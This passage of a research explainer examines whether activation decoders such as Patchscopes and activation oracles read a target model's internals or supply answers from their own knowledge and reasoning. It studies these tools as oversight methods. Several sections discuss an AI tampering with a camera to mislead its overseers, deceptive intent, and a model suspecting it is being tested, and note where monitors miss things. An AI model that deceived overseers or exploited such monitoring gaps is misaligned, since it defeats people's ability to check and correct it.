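| A release date in the United States | May 2, 2003 | September 23, 2003 |
| A team's new home in 2005 | Pizza Hut Park | Emirates Stadium |
| The siblings of a woman | Percy Snow and Eric Snow | Michael Swan and Joe Swan |

The errors help explain which questions a plain Llama could still answer from the reconstructed text. The first reconstruction is good enough to answer a question about the country's currency, but the third leaves out the athletes. The table compares these answers with two versions of Patchscopes. One moves an activation from layer 15 into a single layer of the decoder. The other, the usual version, counts a success at any decoder layer.

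| Fact | Reconstruction from one activation | Patchscopes, one decoder layer | Patchscopes, any decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 44% | 11% | 31% |
| Country of a food | 25% | 9% | 21% |
| Company behind a product | 39% | 7% | 32% |
| Sport of an athlete | 49% | 16% | 73% |
| Position of an athlete | 21% | 8% | 41% |
| Constellation of a star | 5% | 6% | 28% |

Inversion matches or beats the usual version of Patchscopes on the first three tasks but does much worse on the other three. The answers in those last three usually depend on a particular person or star, so a near miss such as "Michael Swan" for "Percy Snow" is useless.

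The shortfall could mean that Patchscopes extracts information besides the text, or it could arise because Patchscopes gets 32 attempts at each question while the inversion method gets one. The T5 model was also still improving when training stopped after two days, so the inverter may have missed text that the activation did contain.

Reading one activation instead of many makes text inversion harder but doesn't prevent it. The decoder only needs to recover enough of the text to answer the question. It may also miss information a researcher wants to find if the target model has stored that information at other positions.

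### What the benchmark can and cannot show

Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks can show whether information about the input survives the target's processing, but not whether the target has added any information. A high score is not evidence that the decoder has read privileged information.

The limitations the researchers report mostly affect the size of the gaps between methods. With a 20-token limit, the plain models' scores probably understate their knowledge. Patchscopes averaged 38% when the researchers ran the jobs in parallel and 49% when they ran them one after another, a gap larger than most of the differences between the text-only model and the trained decoder. They trained inverters for only two layers and relied mainly on question answering. They also tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be easier or harder to invert. However, a larger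 model should also recall more currencies and constellations, which would make the text-only baseline stronger. The objection to the benchmark applies at any model size, because the answers would still follow from the text.

Decoders may still sometimes read more than the text, because two methods can both score 64% while answering different questions correctly, or the same questions in different ways. Li and colleagues say their results don't rule out useful insights from decoders. Their later experiments test more directly whether decoders read more than the text, by giving the target model facts about invented people that the decoder has never learned.

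Text inversion cannot explain some results. Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that were fine-tuned into a target but did not appear in the input. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles could detect subtle steering, where a researcher adds a vector to the target's activations, before the target's text showed any sign of it. The input does not determine the added vector, so recovering the input would not reveal it.

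The same paper found that the oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks designed so that text inversion could not help. They did better at saying why a reasoning model had abandoned a line of thought, but tests with edited text suggested that most of their correct answers repeated keywords from near the activation. The paper recommends that future evaluations include both tasks that control for text inversion and a run without activations.

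A run without activations shows how many answers the decoder can guess from the question, but it doesn't replace the text-only test, because it also removes the decoder's access to the text. Suppose a decoder scores 30% from the question alone, 64% with the text, and 64% with both the text and the activations. The activations then added nothing measurable. If the last score were 80%, the activations would have helped, and the researcher could then ask whether they revealed something about the target or only saved the decoder some work. Some researchers have begun to address the problem during training, following the principle in *Building Better Activation Oracles* of choosing questions that a decoder cannot answer through text inversion.

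## When the decoder answers from its own knowledge

A text-only baseline can show that a benchmark never required the target's activations, but not where a decoder gets an answer that the text doesn't contain. Testing that requires a target trained on facts that were not in the decoder's training data. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, their dataset about invented people, for this purpose. As in the Maria Silva example, the researchers trained only the target on the biographies, then gave it a sentence that included a person's name but no biographical details. The decoder had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x", with the target's activations in place of "x".

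The dataset covers 72 people, with six attributes each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, roughly 36,000 texts in total. The main target model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the decoders were Patchscopes and a model trained on LatentQA data.

### Three versions of PersonaQA

The three versions of the dataset differ in how much a decoder could guess without reading the target's facts.

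| Version | Example | What could help a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, plays cricket | The name and general knowledge |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, skis | Which answers are common |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, plays zephyrball | Nothing |

The LatentQA-trained decoder named the right country for 72% of the people in the stereotyped version, 3% in the shuffled version and none in the fantasy version. With Ministral as both target and decoder, the scores were 100%, 1% and 0%.

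To see what the decoder was saying when it got the shuffled people wrong, Li and colleagues scored its answers again, this time against the stereotyped attributes that the target had not been taught:

| Attribute | Stereotyped target, learned attribute | Shuffled target, learned attribute | Shuffled target, stereotyped attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 94% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% |
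| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 49% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% |

When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, the decoder still answered Pakistan. It gave the stereotyped country more often for this target than for the target trained on biographies that matched the stereotype. This is hard to explain if the decoder's answers reflected what either target had learned.

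Li and colleagues conclude that decoders rely too much on their world knowledge, even when it conflicts with the target's knowledge. This is probably right, but the shuffled version alone can't prove it. The target is also a Llama model, and before fine-tuning it had the same associations between names and countries as the decoder. Its activations over "My name is Mohammad Aziz" may still represent Pakistan, in which case the decoder's answer would accurately reflect the target's stereotype. They may also contain nothing about France, because the sentence isn't a question about where he is from.

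The fantasy version removes the stereotype, since no pretrained model associates Gravos Brixuna with a country. Here Li and colleagues also checked that the target had learned its facts. Given prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it produced 86% of the country tokens correctly, and between 50% and 92% for the other attributes, while a model without the fine-tuning scored zero throughout. Both decoders scored zero on all six attributes. (Patchscopes had one apparent success with Ministral, where the expected answer happened to occur inside a longer word.)

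The decoders failed this test, scoring zero, but it is very demanding because a decoder must produce a made-up word it has never seen, "Veloria". Fine-tuning may have given the target a direction that stands for Veloria, but the decoder has never been taught to connect that direction with the word's spelling. A decoder that reads ordinary concepts faithfully could therefore fail as completely as one that ignores the activations. The shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are real countries, foods and sports.

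### Teaching the decoder about the invented world

In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues gave the decoder the missing vocabulary. They built a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. The target learned about all 200 people. The decoder learned about 160 of them before its LatentQA training, and the test used the other 40.

The decoder's score rose from zero to an average of 24%, ranging from 15% to 33% depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that decoding may depend on knowledge the two models share. But the decoder had never read about the 40 people in the test, so it could not have remembered their attributes. It had learned the list of possible answers. It may have used those words to report what it found in the activations, or it may have guessed from the list. Guessing would be right about 10% of the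 time if all ten values were equally common.

The reverse test is easier to interpret. Li and colleagues kept the decoder that knew the fantasy people and replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had never heard of them. When this target reads one of their names, its activations can't contain the person's favourite food, so no correct answer can come from the target. The decoders still named the right attributes between 12% and 50% of the time:

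| Attribute | LatentQA-trained decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 12% | 24% |
| Food | 45% | 38% |
| Drink | 28% | 34% |
| Music genre | 23% | 42% |
| Sport | 26% | 35% |
| Board game | 28% | 50% |

The trained decoder averages 27%, slightly more than it scored when the target had information about the people. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because the reverse test used names the decoder had learned and the other test used names new to it. But the decoder can score in the twenties even when the target has no information about the people. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses from the short list, especially the 12% on countries. The 45% on foods is well above random guessing, so the decoder probably recovered some names from the activations and gave the foods it had learned for those people.

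Another experiment varied which of the two models had learned the shuffled biographies. It used Patchscopes, with a few names and descriptions as examples, and moved each activation into the same layer of the decoder. With activations from layer 5, accuracy averaged over the six attributes was 3% when neither model had learned the biographies, still 3% when only the target had, and 35% when both had. The results don't include the case where only the decoder had learned them. If accuracy were also 35% in that case, the decoder would be supplying all of the biographical information. The reverse test on the fantasy people suggests that it would supply a lot of it.

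In one partial exception, Li and colleagues gave a target the shuffled attributes of a person, followed by "Their name is", and prompted a decoder for the name. This decoder had learned the stereotyped biographies, which pair the same names with other attributes. From the target's last layers, it produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, but never the full name. It produced no part of the right name when the target had also learned the stereotyped biographies. The decoder therefore did recover something the target had learned, but near the last layer the target is about to output the first name, and the decoder may only have completed that step.

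### What the linear probe leaves uncertain

A linear probe has no world knowledge, so it can help check whether the activations contain the facts at all. Li and colleagues trained one probe per attribute on 160 people from the larger fantasy dataset and tested it on the other 40. The probes scored from 18% to 38% and averaged 25%, about the same as the LatentQA-trained decoder.

A low probe score could mean that there was little to find, and then the decoder was doing about as well as possible. The setup leaves other explanations open:

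- Each probe received a single activation, from layer 15 at the last token of the name. The target might retrieve the fact at a later layer or a later token.
- With ten possible answers, a probe had about 16 training examples per answer and 4,096 numbers in each example.
- The researchers stopped the fitting procedure after five iterations, which may not have been enough for it to settle.
- With 40 people in the test, one person is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the standard error of a score near 25% is about 7 points. Three of the six differences between the probe and the decoder are smaller than this, and the largest is 13 points.

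The target's own knowledge also varied by category, since direct prompting produced the correct token 20% of the time for countries, 91% for foods and 97% for sports. The probe's 18% on countries may therefore be close to everything the target knew, but its 25% on sports is far below the target's 97%. That gap could arise because the probe is weak or because the target does not represent sports information while processing a name.

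### Thirty-two guesses

Patchscopes appeared to do better than the trained decoder on parts of the shuffled version, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games. Its scores are higher partly because the scoring rule counts a success at any decoder layer, which gives Patchscopes 32 attempts at each question with Llama.

Suppose a decoder ignores the activation and has a 3% chance of naming the right sport in any one output. If the 32 outputs are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is $0.97^{32} \approx 0.38$, so the chance of at least one success is

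$$1 - 0.97^{32} \approx 0.62.$$

A method whose guesses each have a 3% chance of being right would be reported as 62% accurate. A chance of less than 1% per guess would be enough to match the 24% that Patchscopes scored on sports.

Real outputs are not independent, because a model tends to repeat the same answers. If all 32 outputs were identical, the chance of success would stay at 3%. Li and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts by asking a plain Llama the same questions 32 times, with different random seeds and no activations. A single answer from a plain model had been right about 3% of the time on sports and never on board games. With 32 attempts, the model scored 19% on each. It scored 7% on music genres, where Patchscopes scored 10%, and 0% on both foods and drinks, where Patchscopes scored 0% and 1% respectively.

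Patchscopes' remaining lead of a few points could come from the activations, but Li and colleagues attribute it to the 20-token limit, which penalizes the plain model's longer answers. Either way, the plain model gets most of the same score on sports and board games without seeing any activations, so most of that score is not evidence that Patchscopes reads them. Scoring a single layer chosen before the test would avoid the problem.

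### Activation oracles on invented people

The results so far come from untrained decoders and decoders trained only on LatentQA data. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, which have more varied training, on their own shuffled dataset of 100 people. They chose shuffling because it breaks the link between names and attributes but keeps the answers in words a pretrained model knows. They made sure nobody kept an original attribute by chance.

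On the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for the untrained decoder to about 14% for the fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no measurable difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 3.5 may have learned the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracle may matter.

These scores are low, but they are better evidence that the oracle reads facts from the activations than a much higher score on countries and currencies would be. The oracle had never seen the biographies, so it couldn't remember them. It had also never received activations from the fine-tuned target, so it couldn't have learned which patterns go with which people. Recovering the input text would give it only a name, which the shuffling makes useless as a clue. Without reading the facts, it could be right only by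 guessing common answers.

Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so a decoder that always gave one of these values would be right 3% to 5% of the time. The untrained decoder's accuracy is about the same, at 5%. The trained oracles' 14% is clearly higher, but some of the increase might come from answering more directly or choosing more popular foods and sports. The 35% on Claude is much harder to explain by guessing. A stricter control would test the oracles on activations from the original chat model reading the same names. Those activations contain the names but none of the facts, so any correct answers would be guesses.

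The best possible score is also unclear. Too few people shared an attribute for Karvonen and colleagues to train a linear probe, so they cite the 25% from the fantasy dataset as the nearest comparison. The targets' own accuracy is no better a guide, because it depended heavily on the form of the question. On yes-or-no questions, where the targets were close to chance, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the targets they were reading. An oracle can apparently use some information that the target has trouble using in that format. The 14% score might therefore reflect most of the information in the activations or only a small part of it.

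Differences in training probably explain some of the disagreement between the two papers. On Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle trained only on LatentQA data did poorly on the invented people, and that most of the gain came from the other training data, especially the task of predicting nearby text. The LatentQA-trained decoder in the earlier experiments had no such extra data. The target models were also trained differently. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs to answer the message "Name: Maria Silva" with a biography, so it may have learned to start retrieving facts as soon as it reads a name. Their oracles also worked better with activations from the whole sentence than with only the activation at the end of the name, which was all the linear probe received.

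### Decoders that resemble their targets

In all of these experiments except the earlier Llama-to-Ministral test, the target and decoder came from the same pretrained model. This makes decoding easier, but it also means the two models share nearly all their knowledge. A decoder from another family might reduce this overlap, but so far such decoders have read activations badly.

When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's activations, it gave roughly correct answers to questions like those in its training. For example, when Llama was instructed to use metaphors from art and design, Ministral described its manner as creative and artistic. But Ministral failed on facts: given Llama's activations over a phrase about paella and the Balearic Islands, it named Japan as the country of origin, while a Llama decoder named the Balearic Islands. Patchscopes, using a fitted mapping between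 the two models, was no more dependable, scoring from 0% to 14% on the six standard facts. Better training might help, but Li and colleagues also note that when two decoders describe the same activation differently, it is unclear which one to believe.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether a decoder benefits from resembling the model it explains. They propose that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They call this advantage "privileged access", which does not mean that the information the decoder reports is privileged.

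Several decoders were trained to describe sparse autoencoder directions from Llama-3.1-8B, then tested on new directions and on whole activations, which they had not been trained on. For the new directions, a language model judged how closely the descriptions matched existing labels. For whole activations, another model used each description to predict which tokens the vector would be active on. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

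| Decoder | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a projection fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five strengths | 40.1 | 43.3 |

On new directions, Qwen scores only six points below the matching model. On whole activations, it scores less than half as high as the matching model, and lower than the matching model does without any training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, a much more capable model, scores even lower. The matching model also needs less data. With 0.8% of the training set, it reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

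The predecessor model does as well as the target itself, so a decoder doesn't have to be the same model to have the advantage. Li, Guo and colleagues propose that the advantage depends on how similar the two models' activations are. Results from the larger Llama support this. It has to receive the activations through a linear projection, and its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers fitted that projection beforehand to align the two models. Some of the difficulty of decoding across models therefore comes from their different coordinates, and better mappings might solve it.

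Shared knowledge seems to explain another part of the advantage. In two further experiments, the team trained Qwen and Llama to predict Qwen's behaviour. One used activation patching, where Qwen reads "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The decoder has to predict whether this changes the output, and to what. Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. In the other experiment, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the decoder had to predict what Qwen would have answered without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%.

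The gap is larger in the multiple-choice experiment, where the decoder receives text but no activations. A copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer partly by considering how it would answer itself. It needs training to do this, since the untrained version scored 8.9%, but it doesn't need to inspect the other model. This helps it predict what the target will do, but makes it harder to tell whether a decoder reads activations, because the decoder's own knowledge is most accurate when the two models are most alike.

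A decoder copied from the target model reads its activations well, but its use of its own knowledge is hardest to detect. Its guesses will usually match what the target has learned, so ordinary questions won't reveal that they were guesses. Disagreements are easier to notice when the decoder comes from another model family, but it may read the activations too poorly for them to mean much. A different family also doesn't guarantee different knowledge. Ministral decoders found the stereotyped countries as easily as Llama decoders did, since both models had learned from similar text. If an auditor builds the decoder from the suspect model, the decoder may also share any hidden trait that model has.

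PersonaQA avoids this problem by keeping the models alike and changing a few facts in one of them. The activations stay similar enough for the decoder to read, and the researcher knows on which questions the two models should differ. Li and colleagues suggest a version that doesn't need invented people. A researcher would collect inputs to which the target and the decoder give different answers, then check whether the decoder's answer changes when it receives the target's activations. Models whose training data ends at different dates would naturally disagree on some questions. If the decoder switches to the target's answer, it has probably used information from the activations. If it keeps its own answer, it may have ignored the activations, or the target may not have retrieved the fact while processing the input. Distinguishing between these explanations would again require a separate test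 of what the activations contain.

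## When the decoder does its own reasoning

Researchers can test whether a decoder supplied a fact from its own weights by teaching the target facts that the decoder lacks, but this doesn't show whether the decoder supplied a step of reasoning. Suppose a target's activations hold the numbers 17 and 24, and a researcher asks the decoder whether their product exceeds 400. The decoder correctly answers yes, since the product is 408. Both numbers came from the target, but the decoder may have multiplied them itself, without the target ever having done so.

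In decoder-side inference, the decoder reasons from what the activations encode to a conclusion the target had not drawn. This differs from confabulation because the activations support the answer, and from text inversion because the premises need not appear in the target's input. For example, a decoder could read a fact that only the target had learned and draw its own conclusion from it. The answer would depend on privileged information but would still be wrong as a description of what the target had worked out.

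### A target that multiplies badly

A correct answer doesn't show which model did the multiplication, because both would get 408. The most useful target is one that multiplied and got the wrong result. Suppose faulty training has left a target storing 398 as the product of 17 and 24. When asked whether the product exceeds 400, a decoder that reports the stored value will say no, while one that multiplies the numbers itself will say yes.

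The test needs some care:

- The decoder must not make the same mistake. A copy of the faulty target might compute 398 by itself, so the researcher should copy the decoder before the faulty training and check that it answers 408 when it reads the question as text.
- The mistake must be in the multiplication. If the target misread 24 as 23, a decoder could multiply 17 by 23 itself, get 391, and appear to repeat the target's error.
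- The researcher should ask for the product itself. "No" is one of only two possible answers and could be a guess, but a decoder would hardly ever arrive at 398 by accident.
- It helps to repeat the test at several layers, since the target needs some layers to multiply. A decoder that said 408 for early activations and 398 for later ones would probably be doing the sum itself until it could read the target's result.

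Wrong answers also occur without deliberate training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a failure they call "answer thrashing", in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written calculations repeatedly gave 24. They had suspected that the model had memorized problems with incorrect labels. If so, the target model held a wrong answer that a decoder would not produce by doing the calculation itself.

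Researchers can also use multiplication problems that are too hard for the decoder. If the decoder fails at three-digit multiplication when given the numbers as text, but names the right products when given the activations of a target model trained to multiply, it probably read the products from the activations instead of computing them.

### Finishing what the target left undone

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an injected activation to complete a target's reasoning on purpose. One of their two-step, or two-hop, questions was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", where the first hop leads to Microsoft and the second to Satya Nadella. They generated 1,104 such questions and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer each hop separately. When given the whole question, Vicuna answered only 9 of the 46 correctly (19.57%).

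They then split the question in two:

1. Vicuna reads "the company that created Visual Basic Script", and the researchers save the activation at the last token.
2. Vicuna reads "The current CEO of", and they replace the activation at its last token with the saved one.
3. The model continues from there.

Patching raised accuracy to 50% (23 of 46 questions), so the patched run correctly answered at least 14 questions that the ordinary run had missed. Asking Vicuna to think step by step gave an accuracy of 35.71%.

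The comparison favours patching because a question counted as correct if any pair of source and decoder layers worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 pairs. The other methods had one attempt and 20 tokens, leaving little room for step-by-step reasoning. The 35.71% figure isn't a whole number of questions out of 46, so it may come from a slightly smaller set. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that they used their knowledge of how the questions were built.

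Still, the experiment shows that a decoder can produce a conclusion that the target model had not reached. The text that supplied the activation did not ask about a chief executive, so Vicuna did not need to retrieve one to process it. Someone who took "Satya Nadella" to be the content of that activation would be wrong about what Vicuna had computed. The attribute experiments described earlier work the same way, using prompts such as "The largest city in x" instead of "The current CEO of".

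Injection has this effect because an activation is an intermediate result, and a copy of the target contains the layers that normally process such results. The copy continues the computation as well as revealing its state, and it can apply more layers than the target had left. In a 36-layer model, an activation from layer 27 has nine layers left. An activation oracle that receives it after its own second layer processes it with 34. Each token the decoder writes then becomes input for another pass through the network, so a long answer allows more computation.

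### When the target resolves each hop

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined when models carry out each step of a two-step question. One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires the model to get from the song to John Lennon and then from him to Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such questions and removed those that a model could still answer with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". Among the questions a model got wrong, they kept only those where it knew both facts separately.

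In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Patchscopes with an entity-description prompt first decoded "John Lennon" at the word "Imagine" around layer 9 on average when the model went on to answer correctly, and around layer 12 when it failed. It first decoded "Yoko Ono" at the last word, "is", around layers 13 to 14 when the model answered correctly and layer 17 when it failed.

Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes resolves the first hop too late. The layers that remain may not contain the fact needed for the second. To test this, they took an activation from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt, which gave the model another chance to use its earlier layers. They call this back-patching. These are the results at the last word of the question:

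| Model | Right answer readable, model correct | Right answer readable, model wrong | Wrong answers repaired by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 40% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 50% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 80% | 65% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 77% | 52% | 62% |

Back-patching at the end of the first hop repaired between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. As in the earlier experiment, an answer counted as repaired if any pair of layers corrected it. Biran and colleagues do not propose back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

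The middle column matters most for decoders. In a third to two-thirds of the cases where the target gave a wrong answer, the decoder could write the right one from the target's activations. The target may have computed "Yoko Ono" and lost it in later layers, or it may have held "John Lennon" and "spouse of" at that position, and the decoder inferred the answer from them. Back-patching makes the second explanation plausible, because the same model often completes the reasoning when it gets more layers. But the two methods may succeed on different questions, so the similar percentages don't prove that explanation.

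This also complicates the layer numbers. Patchscopes finds the first layer from which a decoder can produce "John Lennon", which may be earlier than the layer where the target model does. Biran and colleagues found that the name was often readable in early layers where the logit lens did not show it, and concluded that the activation already encoded it. But the activation might have held only "performer of Imagine", and the decoder might have worked out the name. They also looked for layers where blocking attention between "Imagine" and the last word changed the output. This test doesn't need a decoder, but it shows only that the model moved information between the two positions, not what form the information took.

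### Encoded for which decoder?

"John Lennon's spouse" and "Yoko Ono" refer to the same person, and 17 and 24 determine 408. In one sense, then, an activation that contains the premises already contains the conclusion. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by measuring information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers. The usable information that $X$ provides about an answer $Y$ is

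$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the set after seeing $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ assigns to the right answer $y$ when given $x$, and $\varnothing$ means the reader gets no input and has to rely on how common each answer is.

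Suppose a target model is given one of four equally likely pairs of numbers, and we want to tell from its activation whether their product exceeds 400. The only permitted reader adds up the activation's entries and compares the total with a threshold.

| Pair | Product | Over 400? | Total before the target multiplies | Total after it stores the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 and 24 | 408 | yes | 41 | 449 |
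| 20 and 21 | 420 | yes | 41 | 461 |
| 16 and 25 | 400 | no | 41 | 441 |
| 15 and 26 | 390 | no | 41 | 431 |

Half the answers are yes, so without the activation the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty. Before the target multiplies, every total is 41, so the activation doesn't reduce that uncertainty and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. After the target stores the product, a threshold of 445 separates the yes answers from the no answers, so no uncertainty remains and the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A reader that can multiply gets 1 bit of usable information even before the target multiplies.

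Ordinary mutual information is also 1 bit in both cases, because the pair determines the answer. Processing cannot increase mutual information (the data-processing inequality), but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase usable information. Here, the target's multiplication has created usable information for the simple reader.

Whether an activation "encodes" the answer depends on which functions can be used to read it. Allowing more functions never increases the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing the activation, and may reduce it. If every function is allowed, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and every consequence of the premises in the activation counts as encoded. A language model decoder is much closer to that extreme than a linear probe is.

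For questions about the target's behaviour, the target's own remaining layers are a sensible choice of decoder, because they will act on the activation. In the failed two-hop questions, for example, the activation contained enough for the model's early layers to find "Yoko Ono" when the researchers put it back into them, but the later layers that originally received it could not use it.

Comparing a decoder with a simpler reader could also help detect decoder-side inference. If a linear probe finds the product as easily as the decoder does, the target has probably done the multiplication. If only the decoder finds it, the decoder may have computed the product itself, or the target may have stored it in a nonlinear form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a restricted reader may be unable to use information stored in such a form.

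### What a reporter is for

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a well-known version of this problem in AI safety. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A component called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People then choose a plan whose predicted footage looks good.

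Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Before people approve a plan, the reporter is meant to give them information that only the predictor has.

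"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the situation into human concepts. The human simulator recovers only the footage and the actions, then does its own reasoning to work out what a person would conclude from them. Both give the same answers in training, where people can see what happened. When the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

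The direct translator also does some reasoning. The predictor might store what is at each position $(x, y, z)$, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator has to search the positions for the diamond and determine which description fits. The predictor may never have computed "out of the country", but Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to give that answer. A rule against all inference by the decoder would therefore rule out translation too.

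Their report also shows why a hard test may fail to expose a reporter that relies on its own reasoning. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 weaknesses, and the person operating the system exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter trained on the operator's correct answer could learn to read the predictor's knowledge, but it would also be right if it checked all 100 weaknesses for itself. Similarly, a decoder that reasons well may pass a test that a weaker reasoner would fail.

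Showing that the answers depend on the internal state is not enough either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed for choosing among the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then change whenever the state changed, but they would not describe the state.

### Whose conclusions count?

One could require a decoder to report only conclusions the target has drawn. The best argument for this is that the target acts on its own conclusions. If it holds 17 and 24 but never computes their product, 408, that number cannot explain anything it does. The broader standard, which accepts any true consequence of what the target holds, could also include far too much. As explained earlier, a single activation almost surely identifies the whole prompt. Every consequence of the prompt, including theorems that nobody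 has proved, would then count as something the decoder had read from the target.

The case for accepting any true consequence starts from the diamond example. A guard can't use the predictor's coordinates, so some network has to turn them into "the diamond is gone", and it makes no difference to the guard which one does. There may also be no sharp boundary between restating the coordinates and drawing a conclusion from them. And a target that hasn't yet combined two facts may do so a few tokens later, in which case a decoder that combines them first gives an early warning.

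For factual oversight, the broader standard works better because it accepts answers the decoder infers from what the activations store. Someone guarding a diamond wants to know where it is, and can check the vault to see whether the decoder was right. It would be a mistake to discard the answer because the predictor stored only coordinates and the decoder inferred the location from them. But the decoder's premises have to be missing from the transcript, or another model could reach the same answer from the text alone.

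A decoder's own reasoning can mislead when the goal is to detect the target's intent. Suppose a user who takes a sedative mentions having wine with dinner, and the target recommends taking the tablet with the meal. The target's activations hold both the user's plans and the fact that the sedative is dangerous with alcohol. If the decoder outputs "this advice could harm the user", the warning is correct and useful. But it doesn't show that the target knew the advice was harmful, because the decoder may have connected two facts that the target did not. The difference matters because a target that missed the connection needs to reason better, whereas knowingly giving harmful advice is a more serious problem that needs a different remedy.

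Even for intent, the strict standard cannot require the target to represent the decoder's exact words. A target might carry out a deceptive plan without an internal state for "deception", just as the predictor has no state for "out of the country". "Deception" could still be a fair summary if the states it summarizes produce the deceptive behaviour. The decoder goes too far when it adds a connection that plays no part in the target's behaviour.

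Whether a decoder may do its own reasoning therefore depends on the question. It may calculate the answer to "Does the product exceed 400?", but its own calculation cannot answer "Has the model worked out that the product exceeds 400?", which is about the target model. Because a decoder can give the same reply to both questions, it is hard to tell from the reply whether the decoder calculated the answer or read it from the target's activations.

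### One activation or the whole transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss this problem when examining whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They argue that a model asked afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation could reread the whole transcript and combine clues that it had not combined while writing its response. Their NLA describes a single activation, so they speculate that its verbalizer is "structurally less able to make additional inferences" beyond what the activation straightforwardly encodes.

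The model answering a follow-up question can look back at thousands of tokens, while the verbalizer has only one vector and a fixed prompt. The verbalizer can combine a clue from early in the transcript with one from much later only if the vector contains usable information about both. It also receives no question, so nothing in its prompt suggests looking for signs of a test.

In an evaluation where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention any suspicion. This fits the conjecture, because a verbalizer that readily reconstructed the context and reasoned from it should have mentioned the suspicion more often. However, it also shows that the descriptions can miss a suspicion the model has just stated.

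But one activation can represent several premises. The multiplication example needs only two numbers, and the two-hop questions only a person and a relation. An activation that represented a fictional company, an engineer's affair and a threat to shut the model down would give a verbalizer enough information to conclude that the scenario looks artificial, whether or not the target had drawn that conclusion. The verbalizer can also state the premises and draw the conclusion a few sentences later. Its warm start trained it to imitate descriptions that Claude had inferred from text.

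Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. They consider this the most worrying difference from linear probes and sparse autoencoders, whose simple operations leave less room for it.

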